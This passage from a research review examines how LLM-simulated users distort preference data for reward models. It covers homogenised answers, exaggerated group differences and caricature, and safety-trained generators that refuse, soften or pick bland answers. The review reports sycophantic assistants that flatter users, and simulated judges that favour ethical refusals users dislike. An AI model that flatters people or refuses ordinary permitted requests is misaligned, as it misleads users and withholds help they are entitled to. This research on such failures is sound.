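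When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, two of the three tuned versions did better than their base models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a distance of 0.14. A tuned model may therefore estimate correctly that 30 percent of people disagree with the majority, yet still give the majority's answer every time it simulates a person. One possible reason is that the model plays a helpful assistant who is playing the person, so the same assistant character affects every simulated user's answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possibility, that tuning just makes outputs less varied.

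*SimBench* (2025) compares 13 pairs of base and tuned models and finds that tuning improves predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsens them where people are more divided. It sorts questions by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people choose all the answers equally often. The benefit of tuning disappears at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two options is a split of about 76 to 24. The 70/30 split over the mortgage answers has an entropy of 0.88, which is in the range where tuning makes predictions worse.

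Shared training data is another suspected cause, because models that learn from much the same text may end up with the same default preferences. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 answers to open-ended prompts. The 50 answers most similar to one another came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from a single model if every model had its own distinct answers.

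Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that this research overstates the problem. Answers to the same prompt share vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study also didn't collect human answers, so nobody knows how similar those would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that models favor certain ideas. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river.

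Models can differ widely when they choose from a fixed list. In the airport study described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that switching between sizes of Llama changed the predicted preferences more than changes to the prompt did, including changes to the traveler's description. Neither line of research isolates the effect of training data, so its role in making simulated users similar remains a guess.

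### Too much disagreement

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* seems to contradict all this. It draws on 78 tasks in which real people chose between designs, such as different layouts of an app. The simulated choices were more evenly divided than the human ones, with an average normalized entropy of 0.93 against 0.86. With two options, that is roughly the difference between a 65/35 split and a 72/28 split. The simulated users were often closely divided where people had a clear favorite, and their most popular design matched the human favorite in only 53 percent of the tasks.

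The researchers described the whole audience to GPT-4.1 and had it write the responses of 20 members at a time. When they gave it one person at a time instead, as most preference datasets do, average entropy dropped to 0.28, equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5 between two options. Removing the details about the audience made almost no difference to the group results. The variety therefore seems to have come from GPT-4.1's tendency to make people in a group disagree, rather than from the details about them.

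A developer could easily mistake this kind of variety for success. Ahn and colleagues describe a similar case. Training a generator on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions on new questions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, so the simulated users disagreed almost as much as real ones. But the generator became worse at predicting who held which view. The question-specific differences it predicted correctly fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variation between people.

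### Can developers restore real disagreement?

The easiest thing to try is raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. For Ziaei's most accurate model, raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the answers and barely increased the spread, from 0.50 to 0.51. The model evidently assigned such high probabilities to most of its answers that more random sampling rarely changed them.

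Ziaei also trained a smaller model, rewarding each answer by how common it was among real people in the same country. The spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, because a model earns the highest reward by always giving the most common answer, not by matching the human distribution. Ordinary preference training likewise gives the highest reward to a model that gives everyone the majority's favorite.

Another approach is to have the generator consider several views before it answers. In the survey study by Yu and colleagues, the model wrote five claims for each demographic trait, summarized where they conflicted and then chose an answer. The answers became more varied, and in five of nine combinations of model and subject they came closer to the real distribution than with either simpler prompt. But the model mostly assigned the extra disagreement to the wrong people. On gender and politics, the method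 never predicted individuals' exact answers better than the best simpler prompt did, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on gender fell from 40 to 30 percent.

Mixing generators has a similar weakness. Ziaei sent a random 5 percent of the questions to a different, smaller model, which raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and brought the overall distribution slightly closer to the human one. Accuracy fell from 58.3 to 57.0 percent, about the drop expected from replacing 5 percent of the predictions with those of a much less accurate model. Because the second model was assigned at random, any disagreement that came from the switch was unrelated to the people the simulated users represented. A reward model trained on such labels could not predict that disagreement from the traits in the profiles.

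A developer who only needs the right proportions can ask the generator to estimate the distribution of answers and then draw from it at random. With GPT-4o, this restored the spread of answers to the question about domestic violence but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

Random disagreement isn't always easy to recognize. In the personality study by Xiao and colleagues, the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her produced some of the most varied self-introductions, but 83 percent of the variation in their language was between repeated samples of the same persona. The repeated draws described earlier would expose this noise.

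More detailed profiles don't reliably produce more variety, even though they supply the missing information directly. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) gave seven models 100 open-ended questions and varied how much they knew about 20 invented people. One sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in the range of opinions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently widen the range and narrowed it on some models. A short biography helped a little. Yao measured only how many different opinions came up, so the gain from naming an occupation could come largely from a model's assumptions about what teachers or nurses think. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that extra attributes made personas more alike, and that differences between personas correlated weakly or even negatively with disagreement between the corresponding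 groups of real people.

The higher correlations for long profiles in the study by Peng and colleagues suggest that details about a real person can still add some real disagreement. Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed that study and found that a simple regression on the same personal records explained about twice as much of the variation between people as the simulations did. The records therefore contained information that the generator hadn't used, although the regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same questions.

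## When simulated users do differ, are the differences real or stereotyped?

Groups of simulated users often differ in the same direction as real groups, but by far too much. A generator can make the members of each group nearly identical while exaggerating the differences between groups. The total amount of disagreement may then look realistic, so a developer has to measure variation within groups and between groups separately.

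### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Suppose two equally large groups of real people say how detailed they like answers to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. One group averages 5, the other averages 6, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages around the overall average of 5.5:

real people: 2² + 0.5² = 4.25

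The simulated versions of these groups average 3 and 8, with a standard deviation of only 0.5:

simulated users: 0.5² + 2.5² = 6.5

The total variance is about 50 percent higher among the simulated users than among the real people, although simulated users within the same group barely differ. Group membership explains 6 percent of the variance among the real people and 96 percent among the simulated users. If each group's answers follow a bell curve, a random real person from the second group wants more detail than a random real person from the first about 64 percent of the time. Among the simulated users, this happens practically every time.

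A developer who relied on these simulated users would serve people worse than one who ignored the groups. Giving real people the level of detail simulated for their group (3 or 8) results in an average squared error of 8. Giving everyone 5.5 reduces the error to 4.25, and using the true group averages reduces it only slightly more, to 4.

Preference pairs make exaggeration even easier, because each label can take only two values. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another prefer the short mortgage answer. A generator that always picks the more likely preference will choose the short answer for everyone in the first group and the long one for everyone in the second. This turns a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100, even if the generator's estimates for both groups are accurate.

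Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration in two Claude and two Llama models. The models received people's demographics and answered questions from American and international surveys. Among real Americans, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to 67 percent. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large. A team using the simulations to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72 percent of cases. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

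The 67 percent figure alone doesn't prove stereotyping. If the simulated groups in the example had the correct averages of 5 and 6 but kept their standard deviation of 0.5, group membership would still explain half the variance. The inflated gaps are better evidence, although best guessing could have caused some of that inflation too. Either way, the models added little information about individuals, since a table of the most common real answer for each combination of demographics predicted people's answers at least as accurately as any of the models.

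The problem extends beyond demographics. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found that believing misinformation and sharing it were much more closely linked in simulated survey respondents than in real people. The simulated respondents also gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to social networks. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too closely correlated. A population like that would have few people with unexpected combinations of views, such as conservative plumbers who support congestion charges.

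### Caricatures and outsiders' impressions

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) was an early attempt to measure caricature. It counts simulated text as a caricature if the text is distinguishable from what the model writes for an unspecified "person" and also exaggerates whatever sets the persona apart. Exaggeration is scored on a scale from 0, for text that the model writes about the topic without a persona, to 1, for text that the model writes as the persona without a topic. A simulated nonbinary person who answers a question about computers by discussing LGBTQ+ activism would score close to 1.

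GPT-4 wrote forum comments for 15 personas, most defined by a single label. Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions, perhaps because they gave the model less to write about apart from the persona.

These scores compare GPT-4 only with itself, so they can't show how often real nonbinary people bring up their identity. They also miss stereotypes that don't displace the topic. For example, simulated women scored low, even though GPT-4, when given no topic, had one of them praise her new vacuum cleaner.

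*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 Americans covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

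When asked what life is like for members of a group, simulated users often sounded like outsiders. Each identity was tested with six measures on four models, for 24 comparisons. The simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

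Wang and colleagues blame the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider. Their experiment supports this explanation, since prompting the model with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to what Black participants wrote about themselves.

The models also made each group too uniform. In 100 answers to a question, the GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds the same problem in simulated answers about abortion and immigration, where models often gave a subgroup's majority view far more often than its real members did. A developer who checked only whether the models got each subgroup's majority view right would miss this.

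In the study by Wang and colleagues, changing the identity barely changed the answers when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword it more positively, so the simulations did not resemble outsiders' imitations. This may be the study's most relevant result for preference data, because choosing between two chatbot answers is probably more like judging toxicity than like describing one's life. A generator that only chooses may therefore be more likely to ignore the profile than to caricature it. The risk of caricature should be greater when the generator also writes the user's messages or the tailored answers.

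A model can also exaggerate one difference while nearly erasing another. In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questionnaires on psychological needs and values as people with different backgrounds and personalities. They conclude that it applies a consistent set of implicit theories about how such people would respond. According to a summary by the AI company Symanto, also titled *Beyond Words*, GPT-4o's answers for 7,290 personas reproduced seven of the nine expected compatibilities between values (values that people tend to hold together), but only seven of the twelve expected conflicts. The conflicts it missed involved social change and minority worldviews.

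GPT-4o also disproportionately linked women and nonbinary people to caring for others and for the wider world, while cultural background made almost no difference. Chulvi and colleagues call the first pattern benevolent sexism. We can't tell from invented personas how much of it is bias, because that depends on how strong the link is among real people. The weak effect of culture is at least as worrying for anyone who wants to serve people in many countries.

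### When a model writes the profile

A profile can be biased before the simulated user makes any choices. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models invent more and more of each profile. The first version used only census data on age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model chose further facts, such as education and occupation, from fixed lists. The third added subjective attributes such as political affiliation and hobbies, much as PERSONA does. In the fourth, the model wrote a free description. Six open models produced about a million profiles.

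Li and colleagues then simulated the 2024 American presidential election with 1,000 people per state. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and cast the votes, the census-only profiles came closest to the real result. The vote moved further left as the model added more detail to the profiles, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

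Simulated people with more invented detail in their profiles were also more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare these choices with, but the results show that a profile writer can change preferences that have little to do with elections.

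Part of the election result follows almost mechanically from the profiles. If the model gives too many people a Democratic affiliation, even a perfect simulation of their votes will overstate Democratic support. A shuffled-profile control wouldn't reveal the problem, because the generator would be using each profile correctly. The developer has to compare the profiles with the population.

The free descriptions were also unusually cheerful. They often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. The earlier story of the hungry child and the red roses came from a base model, so some of this cheerfulness may come from training models to be pleasant assistants. The political direction wasn't universal, since one chat model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right.

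### Repeating the profile

Even when a profile describes a real person accurately, a simulated user may mention the profile's contents much more than the person would. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had an automated grader score how often users repeated their demographic details and stated preferences instead of expressing them naturally. On a scale from 1 to 10, simulated users averaged 3.62 and the real people they represented averaged 1.36. The simulated users also volunteered more about their values and experiences, scoring 3.93 compared with 2.54 for the real users.

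The Toledo plumber, for instance, might mention that he is a conservative father of two when asking for a chili recipe. Real people rarely do this because most questions don't require it, but a generator with a page of personal details in its prompt may treat them all as relevant.

A simulated user's repeated mentions of their politics and family affect the preference data even if their eventual choice is reasonable. The assistant will tend to refer to these details in its answers, so the developer collects many comparisons between answers that mention them and few between the ordinary answers that a real user would have received.

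### How rewriting can reward exaggeration

PERSONA always labels the answer rewritten to fit the user's profile as the preferred one. The data therefore contain no examples of an answer being rejected for fitting the profile too closely, and a reward model trained on them could learn that people want answers to reflect their traits.

Suppose tailored and generic answers differ only in how strongly they reflect the user's traits. If real people preferred the tailored answer 60 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry formula would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. At the 96 percent found in PERSONA's own check, the gap would be about 3.2. If the tailored answer always won, training would keep widening the gap until something else stopped it.

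Training an assistant on these scores could push it further than the rewrites went. If a slight emphasis on costs pleased the simulated plumber, the reward model might give an even higher score to an answer that treats every public policy as an attack on tradesmen. That would depend on how the reward model generalized, but the preference pairs would not train it to penalize such an answer.

Castricato and colleagues told GPT-4 to be subtle, which should limit this, but subtlety seems hard for models. When several models wrote personalized answers for PERSONA's benchmark, GPT-4o judged about a third of the answers not subtle. Those answers are separate from the rewrites in the training data, which may be more or less subtle.

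Real people in PRISM-X did not consistently prefer tailored answers. In 17.7 percent of cases they chose the first reply from the assistant whose prompt described them, and in 22.0 percent they chose the standard model's first reply. When they chose one of these two, it was the tailored reply about 45 percent of the time. The tailored replies were shorter, and once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The assistants were fairly small Llama models with simple prompts, so better tailoring might do better. Still, the result is far from PERSONA's assumption that the tailored answer always wins.

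The content of the description also seemed to matter. Participants rated assistants given only their demographics 52 out of 100 on average. Assistants also given a summary of their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings averaged 59, roughly the same as the standard model. Personalizing from demographics alone may therefore have been worse than not personalizing at all, as in the example with two groups.

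The earlier suggestion of using an answer written for someone else as the rejected one would fix only part of the problem. The reward model would have to learn which answer suits which person, but the most closely tailored answer would still always be the chosen one. A developer could teach the model to penalize excessive tailoring by adding overdone rewrites as rejected answers, ideally after real people had shown where tailoring becomes annoying.

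### Do life stories reduce stereotyping?

Longer profiles could help or hurt. If a profile includes only that someone is a plumber, the generator has to rely on its associations with plumbers. A detailed account of his life should give it better evidence, but each extra detail is also something it could stereotype or repeat.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* describes DeepPersona, a project that calls existing personas "shallow and simplistic" and replaces them with full life histories. There is some evidence that descriptions can add variety without demographic labels. In brainstorming tasks, Wang and colleagues found that crowd-written personas of at least five sentences produced a wider range of responses than labels for race, gender or age did in three of the four models. On one measure, though, the range was wide partly because the model repeated details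 from the personas, such as having a cat named George or liking chicken and rice.

Adding detail to a profile doesn't reliably prevent stereotyping, even when the detail comes from real people. Peng and colleagues studied simulated users whose profiles were each built from over 500 of a person's answers, and still identified five distortions, including stereotyping and too little individuality. In PRISM-X, the simulated users that repeated their profiles had the participants' own statements to work from, not just a list of traits.

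The source of a life story matters more than its length. If a model invents the story from someone's age, sex and state, it contains no new information about that person, so it can't improve on the best prediction from those three facts, however vivid it is. Any preferences it adds come from the model. An interview with a real person can contain new information, and in the earlier study by Park and colleagues, interviews moved simulated answers away from the model's default and toward the individual.

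The study by Li and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of length and authorship, because its longer profiles also contained more invented material. A cleaner test would keep a real person's interview and change only the race, age or party stated at the top. If the simulated user then switched to the other mortgage explanation, the label would have outweighed the interview. If the choice stayed the same, the interview might have prevented a stereotyped answer, although it's also possible that neither the interview nor the label affected the generator's choice.

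### Some group differences are real

Removing all differences between groups would also be a mistake. Cheng and colleagues say they want to avoid caricature while still capturing the differences that matter. Poorer students need to hear about the Pell Grant more than richer students do, and religious and irreligious people in PRISM rated answers about God differently. A simulator that ignored income and religion would avoid stereotyping these people but miss these differences in their needs and preferences.

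Simulated users can predict some real differences before anyone has measured them. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave GPT-4.1 the demographics and 258 earlier survey answers of each of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, then had it predict their answers to 22 new questions. The researchers registered the predictions in July 2026, before the new survey began, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have memorized the results.

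They ranked the questions by how much two groups differed, counting the direction of the difference, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The last column shows how well two random halves of the real respondents agreed, which indicates how much of the real ranking was noise.

| Groups compared | Simulated and real ranking | Two halves of the real sample |
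|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The result for city and county residents is impressive and hard to dismiss as a stereotype. The failure on ideology is easier to understand, because many questions covered everyday matters, such as local businesses and windows, on which real conservatives and liberals differed little.

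However, a good ranking doesn't show that the differences were the right size, since the correlations would have been the same if GPT-4.1 had doubled every gap. The simulated residents also varied less than real ones, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could help a researcher identify questions that are likely to divide two groups, but not estimate how far apart the groups are.

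The differences most worth keeping may also be the hardest to simulate. *SimBench* reports that models predicted the answers of specific demographic groups less accurately than those of the general population. The test used questions on which real groups differed most, so the drop in accuracy is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

A developer with some real answers could use them to correct the size of a simulated gap. In the example at the start, dividing the simulated gap of 5 points by five would give the real gap of 1. But shrinking a gap cannot fix one that points the wrong way. GPT-4.1 predicted that Black residents of the Baltimore area would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations. In the real survey, Black residents kept theirs open slightly longer.

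## Can a safety-trained model voice preferences it was trained to avoid?

A safety-trained model can often voice such preferences when the profile states them outright, but less reliably than it voices agreeable ones. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and avoid offensive language, and this training still affects a model when it plays someone else. The simulated data may therefore leave out people who like what the model avoids, or make their preferences seem milder than they are.

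A 58-year-old bus driver with a crude sense of humor might want a speech for his best friend's sixtieth birthday. The two have happily insulted each other for forty years. Given a choice between a filthy roast and a warm, clean tribute, the real man would choose the roast. The table shows four ways a simulated version of him could go wrong.

| What the generator does | In the bus driver's case | Effect on the data |
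|---|---|---|
| Refuses the role | It declines to compare the speeches | His label is missing |
| Softens the view | Writing as him, it asks for "some gentle teasing" | He only ever compares mild speeches |
| Plays the role but chooses the bland answer | It describes his humor correctly, then picks the tribute | His label names the wrong winner |
| Never raises the subject | Writing as him, it asks how to plan a party | No pair tests his sense of humor |

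When a simulated user picks the response that the real person would like less, the error is harder to notice than a refusal. It probably also does more damage, because a reward model trained on that choice learns, for example, that people with a crude sense of humor prefer clean speeches.

### Refusals

Refusals skew the dataset as well as shrinking it when they are more common for some users than for others. Suppose 30 of 100 users prefer the roast, and the generator refuses to answer for 24 of those 30 but for none of the others. If the developer discards the refusals as failed queries, 76 labels remain, and only 6 of them (about 8 percent) favor the roast, although 30 percent of the users prefer it.

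*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found this kind of selection when it repeated classic psychology experiments with language models. In an experiment about favoring one's own group, refusal rates differed sharply between runs with and without a persona, so the remaining answers weren't comparable. The no-profile baseline described earlier has the same weakness, because if the generator refuses more often in one version of the test, the two accuracy scores cover different questions.

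Refusals also depend on the company that made the model. Lipphardt et al. (2026) asked language models to judge how heavily chatbots had moderated their answers. According to Lantern's summary of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every request, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed them all.

### Softened characters

Fictional villains are an extreme test of whether a model can play someone unlike itself. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A grading model started from 5 points, deducted points for each lapse in the portrayal and added a small bonus for longer dialogues. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

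The largest drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. This drop matters more for preference data than the results for villains, because many users are sometimes selfish but few are villainous. For example, someone might want advice on getting the best price for a car without being reminded to consider the seller.

Models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool", and the rival answered with threats and shoving. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

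The evidence that safety training causes the decline is suggestive at best. The study didn't compare the same model before and after that training. The Claude models ranked much lower for villains than for general chat, as one would expect if strong safety training were the cause, but Qwen3-Max had the lowest villain score. The pattern for single traits is also less clear than the overall decline, since deductions linked to loyalty in the paragons (3.43) were about as large as those linked to manipulativeness in the villains (3.39).

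Crudeness may be less of a problem for models than deceit or selfishness. Francis Begbie, the foul-mouthed brawler from *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest villains for them to play, with an average deduction of 1.29, compared with 3.88 for the hardest character.

Softening could also make a whole simulated population look too harmonious. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation, warns that safety-tuned models often suppress partisan and confrontational behavior. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) raises a similar concern about "illusions of consensus", but states that its evidence on the cause is only correlational.

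### Views that clash with the rest of the profile

A model simulating a person can also leave out an opinion because it is unusual for that person's demographics. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studies "incongruous personas", which pair a trait with a view that surveys show is less likely among people with that trait, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Yet 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

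Each persona consisted of one demographic label and one stated opinion. Seven models, all now old, wrote statements from the persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt.

| Subject of the opinion | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

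When the prompt directly stated an unusual political opinion, the models still failed to express it about a quarter of the time. The generator would presumably fail more often if it had to infer a preference from a life story.

Safety training can't be the main explanation for this failure, because the failure affected both liberals with conservative opinions and conservatives with liberal ones, and preference tuning made the models better at expressing the opinion they were given. In the Llama-based models, the success rate was 81.1 percent after training on example answers alone and 90.3 percent after reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the gains were larger for opinions associated with liberals and women, and the statements became less varied, consistent with the general narrowing described earlier.

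A model's own survey answers barely predicted which opinions it would express well. It was better at expressing the side it had chosen in the survey only 51.5 percent of the time. A developer therefore can't find out which opinions a model will express poorly just by asking for its own.

### Choosing the bland answer

A generator that writes convincingly as the bus driver may still pick the clean tribute. The clearest evidence of this tendency comes from models judging without a profile. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two models judge about 50,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two anonymous answers. A classifier identified refusals on ethical grounds and refusals for technical reasons, such as having no live data. The table shows how often each kind of refusal won, excluding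 ties.

| Judge | Ethical refusals | Technical refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |

Users disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models disliked technical refusals more. If one assistant wrote the roast and another declined to write insults, a generator with these defaults would be too likely to choose the refusal. A good profile might correct this, but it would have to overcome a preference that most users don't share.

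Profiles change models' judgments about safety, though not always accurately. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people from different demographic groups rated the safety of generated images, and a Gemma-based model was tested on matching each group's ratings. Its ratings correlated with the group's at 0.23 (Kendall's tau) when the prompt named the group and at 0.024 when it didn't. The study calls the improvement small and inconsistent.

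*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) gave simulated annotators different identities and asked them to identify hate speech. Annotators from the targeted group flagged too many harmless posts, while those outside it missed more of the hateful ones. Richer profiles improved the results. The extra flags may partly reflect an assumption that members of a group all take offense at the same things. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that communities have varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. A simulated member who objects to all such words would misrepresent real members who use them affectionately.

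Changing the generator also adds some disagreement, but it is unrelated to the profile, as with the mixed generators described earlier. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two models disagreed on the safety labels of 10 to 20 percent of samples. The paper cites earlier findings that models disagree about safety less than people do.

A developer could test for bland choices more directly by finding real people who chose the blunter or cruder of two harmless answers and counting how often their simulated versions do the same. Some of the profiles should state this preference outright. If the generator still picks the milder answer for those profiles, missing information can't be the reason.

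### Subjects that only humans raised

Although PRISM-X also told its simulated users to discuss something controversial, Kirk and colleagues found that the clusters on abortion, Israel-Palestine and UK immigration contained only human messages. They attribute this to safety training, which makes models reluctant to bring up sensitive political subjects.

That is plausible, but other causes probably contributed. GPT-4o couldn't have raised events from after its training, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another subject that only humans raised. The policy debates it tended to raise instead are probably common in its training data. The study didn't compare GPT-4o with a less safety-trained generator, which could have separated these causes.

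People have clear preferences about how an AI should answer questions on the missing subjects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed which features of an answer predict people's choices. In the original PRISM data, giving substantive information in answers to questions about abortion raised their chance of being chosen by 11 percentage points. On controversial subjects generally, participants disliked both answers that declined to give an opinion and answers that asserted one firmly. Simulated users who never ask about abortion can't provide data on which answers people prefer on that subject.

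Taking the prompts from real people, as PERSONA does, solves this problem, but the generator may still soften the answers it writes or choose bland ones.

### Bringing the missing people back

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) try to cover the full range of possible people, including rare and extreme ones. They have a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of a program that writes profiles, and they keep versions whose personas give more widely spread answers to questionnaires. The finished program first writes a short description of where each person falls on the relevant scales, such as cautious to reckless, and then expands each description into a full profile.

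On a personality questionnaire that played no part in the search, 100 of these personas covered 62.9 percent of the range of 1,000 real people. Personas based on American demographics covered 51.5 percent, and a fresh sample of real people covered about 91 percent. In conversation, the new personas got frustrated after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while personas from the older methods stayed polite and cooperative. The older personas also told jokes in a few repetitive formats, while some of the new ones' jokes were dry or dark.

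The same safety-trained model, Gemma 3 27B, played all the personas in the main questionnaire tests, so some of the usual blandness must come from the profiles rather than from an inability to play anyone else. Just writing in the bus driver's profile that he likes filthy jokes may help a good deal. But covering a wide range of people doesn't show that each simulated person makes the right choices, and the study didn't test preferences between chatbot answers.

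Paglieri and colleagues warn that wide coverage can also bring back biased, hostile or antisocial personas that tuning normally suppresses. They propose a safety filter after the first stage, which would remove or restrict these personas before the program writes their full profiles. The developer can then change the filter without repeating the search. But filtering by persona is imprecise for preference data, because it might remove the bus driver for being abusive yet keep a courteous person who wants help with fraud.

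### Other remedies

Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so they may be more likely to sound unpleasant. But the earlier comparisons showed that some of their extra variety is error. Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that less tuning can make a model worse at expressing the opinion in its profile.

A developer could instead train a simulator on what real users write, including their rudeness. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users in its data tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests, and many of the prompts that earned praise were attempts to get harmful help. A simulator trained on those conversations could learn to reward such help along with harmless bluntness. *HumanLLM* (2026), which trains models to imitate human psychology, including traits such as antagonism, acknowledges this conflict between realism and safety.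 It recommends additional safety training and monitoring before anyone uses such models outside research.

Human data is the most reliable remedy, and a developer may need it only for the affected subjects. Refusals help identify those subjects, but softened views and bland choices look like ordinary answers, so the developer also has to check a sample of apparently successful labels. The choice of annotators matters too. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked slang and informality, while annotators in PRISM and HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset from Anthropic, disliked informality and jokes. A developer who used only annotators like those in PRISM and HH-RLHF could spend a lot of money and still miss the bus driver's preferences.

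### Should a reward model serve these preferences?

Leaving such preferences out misrepresents real users. It also means that a developer who tests an assistant only on polite simulated users won't learn how it treats rude ones. Liu and colleagues add that simulations that can't represent unusual combinations of views could reinforce stereotypes and deepen political divisions.

There is also a strong case for caution, because people sometimes prefer harmful answers. *EvalTree* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena comparisons in which an automatic filter flagged exactly one of the two answers as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 51 percent of these comparisons and the other answer in 28 percent, and the rest were ties. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that general Arena votes did little to encourage less harmful answers. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to favor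 harmful answers, and a personalized one could learn to favor them for the users who most want them.

It helps to ask who could be harmed by satisfying a preference. The bus driver's roast affects two friends who both enjoy it. Wanting lower immigration, or a direct answer about abortion, is lawful and common, even if others find it offensive. An assistant can accommodate these users in tone and substance without hurting anyone. It should decline to help with violence, harassment or fraud, regardless of the user's wishes or profile.

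Preferences that mainly harm the person who holds them are harder to judge. In PRISM-X, participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic assistants, which flattered them or agreed too readily, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The simulated users favored sycophancy to a similar degree. GPT-4o thus avoided the subject of abortion but reproduced people's preference for flattery, so the preferences a generator avoids expressing are a poor guide to which ones are harmful.

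People also disagree about when crude language becomes harmful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that annotators had labeled hateful, offensive or normal, and found that 42.6 percent of disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found that the choice of system largely determines what counts as hate speech. A developer who lets the generator decide is therefore adopting one company's threshold, probably without knowing what it is.

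A better approach is to record people's preferences as faithfully as possible and then decide openly which ones to serve. Movva and colleagues show that this can work. When they corrected the labels on Arena examples that rewarded harmful answers, safety improved by 37 percent on a standard test of reward models, with no loss in overall performance. They also personalized a model's predictions using only selected features of the answers. A developer could use this method to let profanity and bluntness vary between users while keeping the rules on harassment the same for everyone. For example, the model would give the bus driver his roast but would not help him write abusive messages to a colleague.

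## Can weighted mixtures of reward models stand in for a population?

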